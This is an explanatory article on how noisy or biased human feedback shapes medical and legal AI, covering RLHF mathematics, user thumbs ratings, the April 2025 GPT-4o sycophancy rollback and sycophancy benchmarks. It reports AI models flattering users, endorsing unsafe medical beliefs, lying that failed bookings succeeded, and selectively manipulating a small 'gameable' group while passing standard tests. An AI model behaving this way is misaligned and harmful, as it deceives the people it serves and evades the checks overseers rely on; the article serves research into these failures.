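# Noise and error in the human feedback used to train medical and legal AI

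## How human judgements become a training signal

AI systems that answer medical and legal questions learn partly from human feedback, meaning any human judgement of a model's output that developers use to train the model. A user may click a thumbs-up, a paid worker may pick the better of two answers, or a doctor or lawyer may score an answer, sometimes against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Anyone who gives such a judgement is a rater, and a rater without professional training in the subject is a lay rater. Developers convert the judgements into numerical scores and train the model to write answers that get high scores. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered in ChatGPT.

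Raters make mistakes, and the training process has no separate source of truth to check their judgements against. The damage a mistake does depends on its kind, who made it and how strongly the training optimises for the raters' feedback. Researchers have studied these problems more closely in medicine than in law, so some conclusions about legal AI rest on indirect evidence.

Human feedback enters late in a model's development. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and a base model tends to continue a text even when a user would want an answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completed a sentence about who was US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further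 training, answered in two sentences.

That further training has several stages, some of which need no human opinion because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. A program can rarely check advice to a patient in this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward from a proof checker tracks correctness directly, while a reward from human comparisons tracks what the raters prefer. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels in the latest systems.

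### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee. The model writes two answers. The first is to take ibuprofen, with a dose and a note about taking it with food. The second is to take paracetamol, with a warning that combining ibuprofen and warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding and a suggestion to check with a pharmacist.

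The model can give two different answers to the same question because it assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws from that distribution, which researchers call the policy. A rater reads the two answers and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

A preference label holds very little information. Some interfaces collect more. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters marked each preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but Lambert reports that the developers reduced the result to a win or loss before training. A rater who knew that the ibuprofen answer could put someone in hospital and a rater who mildly preferred the other answer's tone would produce the same training label. The label is also purely comparative. If both answers had missed the interaction, the rater would still have picked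 one, and it would have been recorded as the preferred answer.

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model to score answers in the raters' place. This reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number for any question and answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

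To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function, σ, of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels. If the model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, the loss is only 0.13 and the label changes the model little. If the model scores it two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

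The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer leaves every probability unchanged. A score therefore ranks an answer against others but cannot establish that it is safe. The formula also gives the lower-reward answer some chance of being picked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this lets the model accommodate a noisy or unreliable labeller. The survey also notes that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, which may be worse than it could have been as a result.

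### Moving the policy

In the last step the model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do not let this run freely. The reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons. They therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Shapira and colleagues write the objective as

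$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π_base the model at the start of this stage. The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the base model's, and it is zero when the two match. The optimisation strength is β. A larger β reduces the weight of the KL penalty, which pushes the policy harder towards high reward.

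In the idealised case this problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Suppose the warfarin question has only two possible answers, the starting model writes the paracetamol answer 30% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the ibuprofen answer. With β at 1, the paracetamol answer's share rises to 54%. With β at 3, it rises to 90%. The formula would raise the ibuprofen answer's share in the same way if the reward model had learned from the labels to score that answer higher. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it is a good guide to the direction in which they change the probabilities.

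Papers define β differently. Lambert uses it for the weight on the penalty, as does *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), so in both a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. The default of 0.0001 in Wolf and colleagues' experiments corresponds to a β of 10,000 in the formula above.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by training the policy directly on the preference labels. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, the method in *KTO* (2024), learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. It therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which make up most feedback according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

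Developers seldom stop after one pass. Once the policy has changed, it writes answers unlike the ones the raters saw, and the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Developers usually address this by running another training cycle, in which they collect new labels on the new policy's answers, update the reward model and train the policy again.

### Random and systematic error

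Random errors have no consistent direction. One tired rater means to choose the paracetamol answer but clicks the wrong button, and another makes the opposite mistake. These errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. Systematic errors go in the same direction across raters. If most raters have never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, most will prefer the shorter, more reassuring ibuprofen answer, and adding more raters from the same pool will not correct the error.

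A calculation shows how differently the two behave. In both cases below, raters judge the warfarin question independently and the majority decides. In the first, each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the safer answer, so the errors are scattered. In the second, the chance is 40%, because the raters as a group favour ibuprofen.

| Number of raters | Majority picks the safer answer, if each rater has a 70% chance | Majority picks the safer answer, if each rater has a 40% chance |
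|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | about 2% |

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a large group over one person. It shows that when raters choose independently between two answers, adding raters makes the majority more reliable if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. A developer who responds to doubtful labels by buying more of them can therefore move closer to the truth or towards near-certain error, and the two cases can look alike from the vote counts alone. The assumption of independence is also generous. Raters who share instructions, training or a deadline tend to share mistakes, so a hundred of their labels carry less information than a hundred independent opinions would.

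Lambert lists several biases that are common in preference data, including preferences for longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and appealing openings. He also lists sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants even when it is wrong. Raters who favour agreement encourage this tendency through their labels. Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which reflects a tendency in the raters that labelling instructions may never mention.

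A developer can sometimes turn systematic error into random error. For example, a rater may tend to choose whichever answer appears first. If the software shuffles the order, that habit favours each answer equally often, and more labels can average out the resulting error. Shuffling doesn't help with the warfarin question, because the raters lack the knowledge to judge what the answer says, wherever it appears.

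### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Developers usually have no correct labels to compare against, so they check their raters against one another. The crudest check is the percentage of cases in which raters give the same label. This percentage makes the raters look more reliable than they are when one label is rare, as the label for dangerous answers usually is.

If two doctors review the same 100 answers and each mark five as dangerous and the rest as safe, with only one answer on both dangerous lists, they agree on 92 of the 100. Two people who each picked five answers at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors' kappa is 1.5 divided by 9.5, or about 0.16.

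In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a clinical checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item, they reached 97% agreement but a kappa of only 0.027.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales, which makes it convenient for large labelling projects. But it is sensitive to rare labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four text-labelling studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raw agreement passed 85% in all four, while alpha stayed below 0.45. With only 100 texts, changing a single label in such cases could move alpha dramatically, so a low value on a small sample is weak evidence that the raters are unreliable.

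For numerical scores, such as a doctor's mark out of ten, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or chance. It has several versions. Suppose one doctor scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a second scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The version that measures only consistency is 1, while the version that measures exact agreement is 0.83. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all the single-score versions, because a gap between them exposes systematic error and near-equal values indicate its absence. This works only for bias that differs between raters. If both doctors gave identical scores that were all one point too high, both versions would be 1.

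No agreement statistic can detect an error that all the raters share. Suppose three lay raters sort twenty answers about medicines by tone, marking calm answers safe and alarming ones dangerous. They agree on all twenty, so kappa and alpha are both 1. The ibuprofen answer is calm, so all three mark it safe. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) distinguishes reliability from validity. Agreement shows that raters apply a standard consistently (reliability), but not that the standard measures what it should (validity). Biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can a tight deadline, since hurried raters fall back on the same superficial cues.

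James notes that domain experts are often essential for labelling legal text, because lay raters misread specialised concepts, but also that a group of similar experts may agree strongly while amplifying a bias they share. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it may come from careless raters or from a question that competent people answer differently.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

Shapira and colleagues name medicine and law as high-stakes domains, where a sycophantic model can validate unsafe beliefs and reinforce decisions that conflict with expert guidance. A combination of features makes human feedback difficult in these fields.

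Errors in one direction do far more harm than errors in the other. The person on warfarin may have a haemorrhage if they take ibuprofen, but only some knee pain if they avoid it needlessly. A preference label gives both mistakes the same weight. If missing the interaction is a thousand times worse than warning needlessly, a model that misses it once in 500 conversations does more harm than one that gives a needless warning in every second conversation, although the first model makes far fewer errors.

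The harm also comes long after the rating. A user clicks the thumbs-up within seconds of reading, any bleeding starts days later, and nobody goes back to change the rating. The same delay occurs in law. Suppose someone preparing a claim without a lawyer asks for a supporting precedent, and the model supplies a case name, a court, a year and a fitting quotation, all invented. The answer looks like what the person asked for, so the person approves it. Weeks later, the judge or the other side's lawyer searches for the case and can't find it.

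Raters may also not know enough to judge an answer. Lambert's core intuition for why preference data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. That is plainly true of a dinner invitation, but it fails for the person with the sore knee, who asked because they did not know the answer. A lay rater on a labelling platform may be no better able to judge the reply.

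An invented precedent is easier to catch than a missed drug interaction, which affects how much work a remedy would take. Anyone with access to a legal database can expose the precedent in a minute if they think to look it up. The ibuprofen answer leaves the interaction out, so it contains no suspicious claim to check. To notice the omission, a rater has to already know about the interaction or check every drug against every other.

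On this definition, the stakes depend more on the question than on the profession. Asking when a clinic opens is a medical query only in name, since the user soon finds out whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer means a wasted trip. The same chatbot may get the warfarin question a minute later, and its answer will have the same thumbs-up button.

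## Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and other approval signals from users

Approval signals such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart reaction crudely show whether a user liked an answer, but not why. Some companies also count a user's decision to keep chatting. Developers get these signals free from people already using the product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists further attractions: a company could use the signals to retrain its model continuously, and satisfied users tend to use a product more.

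Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a report from Meta, that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what everyday users want. This argument for user feedback is persuasive on matters of taste, since nobody knows better than the user whether an answer was too long, but much less so when the user asked because they did not know the answer.

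### What one click records

Suppose a man with angina takes bisoprolol, a beta blocker that reduces the heart's workload. He feels well, blames the tablets for his tiredness and tells a chatbot that he wants to stop them today. Stopping a beta blocker suddenly can make angina worse and may trigger a heart attack. A cautious answer would include this warning, acknowledge that the tablets may be making him tired, and suggest asking his doctor about a lower dose or a gradual withdrawal. An agreeable answer would be that he knows his own body and that plenty of people feel better without the tablets.

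A user who gives a thumbs-up to a medical or legal answer that agrees with him may have found it accurate, kind or short, or may have been glad to hear what he had already decided. If he gives a cautious answer a thumbs-down, he may be objecting to a factual mistake, a lecturing tone or the advice itself. The developer receives only the rating, without the reason for it. If the user can tell whether an answer is friendly and agrees with him, but can't tell whether it is safe, his ratings will mostly reflect tone and agreement.

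A second user asks almost the same question about a different medicine, which her doctor has already said she no longer needs. She also gets an answer that agrees with her and gives it a thumbs-up, but this time the answer is correct. A model trained on both records learns that people who want to stop a medicine like being told they can.

The click also gives less information than the preference label in the warfarin example. The man with angina saw only one answer, whereas a rater comparing two answers sees both, so nobody finds out whether he would have preferred the cautious answer had he seen both.

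### Who clicks, and when

Most users never rate a response. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, spread over 2% of conversations. Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages in Meta's assistant.

A product with millions of users still collects plenty of clicks at these rates, but the people who click may differ from the people who don't. If a share s of readers are satisfied, and satisfied readers click with probability a while dissatisfied readers click with probability d, then

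$$\text{positive share of all thumbs} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,d}$$

The invented figures below show what happens if 1,000 patients read each answer about the beta blocker and annoyed readers click three times as often as satisfied ones.

| | Cautious answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied readers | 600 | 900 |
| Thumbs-up (1% of satisfied readers) | 6 | 9 |
| Thumbs-down (3% of dissatisfied readers) | 12 | 3 |
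| Positive share of thumbs | 33% | 75% |

Most people who read the cautious answer were satisfied with it, but two-thirds of its ratings are thumbs-down. Collecting ten times as many ratings would make the 33% approval rate more precise without correcting this systematic error. The error adds to an existing one, which is treating satisfaction as a measure of safety.

The timing of ratings also distorts them, and Anthropic's researchers found signs of this in users' ratings of its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and used an AI classifier to flag those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The flagged interactions received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than the average interaction, consistently across subject areas.

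A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average. Users who had acted on the assistant's advice, for example by sending a message it drafted, rated it well below average, and many of them expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can form a distorted picture of reality without noticing. Ratings can therefore reflect harm only if users recognise it before they rate, and the man with angina rates his answer before any harm to his heart has occurred.

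These ratings are limited evidence because they applied to whole conversations, they came from users who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Risky conversations were more common in personal subjects, including healthcare and wellness.

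Users sometimes say what was wrong in their next message, which a thumbs-down cannot show. For example, "You forgot that I take warfarin" identifies the fact the answer missed. Researchers disagree about how useful such messages are for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chat logs, found that praise was rare and complaints were common in later turns, and describes this feedback in its title as noisy for learning. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is more optimistic, as its title indicates, and its method includes revising answers both with the user's specific comment and from the conversation alone. Even if the optimistic view is right, it applies to comments that identify a problem, not to clicks.

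### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involving approval signals is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two public explanations, reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

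OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

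OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, may have combined to contribute to sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial by itself. It believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI also defended the signal it had added, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

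Two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary signal scores the cautious beta-blocker answer one point above the agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer two points higher. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, the cautious answer leads by 0.4. If some other change halves the primary signal's weight and there is no thumbs signal, the cautious answer leads by 0.5. With both changes, the agreeable answer leads by 0.1, and training begins to favour it. OpenAI published no measurement of how much each of its changes contributed.

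The company had checked the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. None of the tests required before deployment measured sycophancy.

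OpenAI launched the model despite testers' unease because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B tests were a weaker safeguard than they appeared. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other things, so the company was partly checking the model against the same kind of signal that had helped to train it, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on that measure.

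By Sunday 27 April, the staff monitoring the release could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's promised remedies mostly gave human judgement more weight relative to metrics. The company said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had also recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

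OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That would catch some of the regret that an instant click misses, but only when users connect the harm to the advice. A man who has a heart attack three weeks after stopping his tablets may never link it to what the model told him. OpenAI's other remedy was to train explicitly against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of leading questions put to 106 models, cites a later document that covers the rollback and describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

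### An early experiment with simulated users

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it cannot show the effect of approval signals alone. Williams and colleagues had tested that effect in 2024. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users. The same Llama model produced most of the users' ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced the rest. The researchers trained the assistant on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

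In the first of four settings, a therapy-like conversation, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. In the second, the assistant tried to buy a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

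Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. The model encouraged drug use and violence, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the risks when users were undecided about something harmful, and it endorsed extreme political opinions. The booking result most resembles the invented legal precedent, because in both cases the user approves an answer without seeing that it has failed.

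In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the simulated users sensible and only a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told the groups apart using background information about each user, even when that information did not describe the person as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earned more approval than answering everyone the same way.

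Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Standard tests do worse, because their questions may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. On published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

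Williams and colleagues also tested two remedies, with limited success. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like talk. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

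The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but gives little evidence of how often a real product would produce it. All the feedback was simulated, and the researchers call it unrealistic in the setting about trying something harmful. The main model was small even for 2024, though the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. Unlike OpenAI's training, the basic set-up had no second reward signal to counteract the first. A later section covers how such errors grow over repeated training cycles.

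### What happened with real users

Meta has since run the test on live products. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would receive a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts users gave. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because people seldom send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data for such cases helped only marginally.

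The team then used this score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

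The goodbyes appeared because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to a user who had not finished. The paper's introduction reports the 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the paper's scores for that version show that both fell.

Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions. That may not matter much in casual chat, but in medicine "Are you taking anything else?" is often the most important sentence in the reply, and it is the question the person with the sore knee most needed to hear.

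A second Meta team found the same tendency in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. As a result, a model trained to predict the ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to leave ratings at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Some kinds of conversation attracted more positive ratings than others, so the predictor could base its score on the topic instead of the answer. It also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed in earlier turns.

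The twelfth version failed. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred its answers to the previous version's more than 70% of the time, but real users became less engaged. Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The team still uses them to help rank several of the model's answers to a prompt when selecting examples for further training. Preferences from trained annotators supply the main reward, and the team treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting its reward model.

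This is good evidence about how approval signals fail, but it comes from a social product whose stated goal was engagement. A medical chatbot developed with the same procedure could still be unsafe if its annotators cannot recognise a dangerous answer.

Other training data can dilute the bias in raw clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it score up to 32 candidate answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Users appeared to favour such answers, but choosing the reward model's highest-scoring answer neither raised nor lowered their rate by much.

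### How often medical models give in

In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, became convinced through conversations with an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts that his son consulted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited. The doctors contradicted the AI's account of their study, but Riley still refused treatment. He later relented, but it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

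Manoranjan and colleagues tested how readily nine models adopt a patient's mistaken belief, using 1,391 written cases. After each model made a diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted three times on a different, wrong one without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it resembled the right one. They did so 43% of the time when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of dismissive doctors.

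Newer commercial models did better. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient proposed a disease the researchers had invented, the rates were 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 50% for the older open model Gemma-3-27B. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, accepted the invented disease 26.2% of the time.

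Agreeing with the patient explains only part of this instability. In another 19.5% of conversations, the models moved to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. A patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who argued for a specific disease. Some apparent agreement therefore reflects a more general tendency to change answers under pressure.

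Patients who asked for unsafe advice were even more successful. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient demands a medicine or a risky change of treatment, wants to manage a problem at home, or resists seeking care. A doctor checked the safe answer for every case. Across 20 models, the rate of unsafe agreement changed as follows.

| Turn | What the patient does | Unsafe agreement |
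|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises the unsafe belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The dip at the third turn came mainly from evasive answers rather than a return to safe advice. Most of the models gave the safe answer at first, so a lack of medical knowledge does not explain the later failures. Explicit instructions to avoid sycophancy reduced unsafe agreement over the whole conversation from about 58% to 44%. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of any model, 21.9%, and several others exceeded 60%.

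Another large study, *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), found far lower rates in 1.2 million trials on five open models with 500 medical questions. The models gave in 6.99% of the time when the user made a false claim after a correct answer, and 2.53% of the time when the false claim was part of the original question.

Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen2.5-72B. In Ping and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B gave in to a single challenge 0.41% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 9.45%. In Joy and Farhan's, they agreed with unsafe beliefs in 34.9% and 65.4% of their answers, respectively. Differences between the tests could explain the gaps. Ping and colleagues challenged the model once on a factual question and used GPT-OSS-120B itself to judge the answers, although its verdicts agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.87). Joy and Farhan applied pressure for four turns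 and counted replies that supported the patient's belief as unsafe even when they included warnings. A percentage for "medical sycophancy" therefore means little without a description of the conversation that produced it. Ping and colleagues also found that the rate varied more between medical questions than between models.

They also found that, after an initial correct answer, the odds of a model giving in were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user claimed to be a layperson. Invented evidence made models more likely to give in when it came with the original question, but less likely when it came as a later challenge.

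An answer can also be harmful without being false. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, and a soothing reply feels helpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* explains that an accommodating reply can reinforce the fear, whereas a clinician would try to set up an experience that disproves it. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, a study of chatbots' advice about unruptured brain aneurysms, anxious wording mostly moved the advice away from what a team of specialists had agreed. In both cases, the user might well click thumbs-up.

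None of these experiments traced the behaviour to thumbs ratings in the training data. The closest evidence comes from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had gone through later training. This suggests that the later stages are the source, but they include imitation of example answers as well as learning from preferences, so approval signals are only one possible cause. A later section covers Shapira and colleagues' explanation of how preference training can amplify the tendency.

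### Legal answers

Nobody has published a legal counterpart to Anthropic's analysis of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the evidence for law comes from how models behave with simulated clients. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 461 consultations based on Chinese and US court opinions. For each one, legal experts wrote down what the client believed and what the court found. On average, about 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. A model interviewed the client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo.

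Models often accepted the client's account and built a favourable argument on it. In one illustration, a client believes that an agreement is invalid. The model asks questions that invite the client to confirm this, then repeats the unsupported conclusion in its memo. A competent lawyer would have asked what the client could prove. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the relevant facts but scored only 0.36 for asking the follow-up questions that experts considered necessary.

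Approval signals discourage those questions. A client who believes that a contract is void may resent being asked whether anyone witnessed the alleged threat, and may be delighted with a memo that takes the threat for granted. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the simulated clients to rate the advice they received, so this is an inference from the Meta results. The inference is plausible because the client has the same difficulty as the patient. They can see whether the memo supports them, but not whether a court would.

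Legal models also defer to the documents they are given. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, correct or extend one another, and compared the results with those on medical questions. One test altered the supplied legal texts, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models did so more. In medicine, by contrast, verified sources reliably improved the answers.

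A model that defers to an apparent authority can also end up giving the user the answer they want. A tenant who pastes a repealed regulation into a chat and asks whether it protects them may get a confident yes, with a citation they recognise, and so has good reason to click thumbs-up.

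## Raters without medical or legal training

Developers who distrust users' clicks as feedback can pay people to compare answers instead. Paid raters label every answer they receive, so the feedback no longer comes mostly from annoyed users. The raters also have no treatment or lawsuit of their own at stake. Paid lay raters can still make mistakes, for two separate reasons.

Raters without medical or legal training may lack the knowledge to spot an error in an answer, so they judge it by what they can see, such as its fluency, length and confidence. This tends to produce systematic errors in the ratings. Raters may also have no settled view of an answer but enter a rating because the task requires one, which often produces random error.

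### What lay readers miss

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer them as well. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers as high for 56% and low for 44%. In one experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten questions, with one answer per question and no indication of who had written it.

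Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. The gap between the last two figures was not statistically significant, which suggests that participants could not tell the two kinds of answer apart. If a developer had discarded every answer in the original mix that participants called invalid, the share of accurate answers would have risen only from 56% to 58%.

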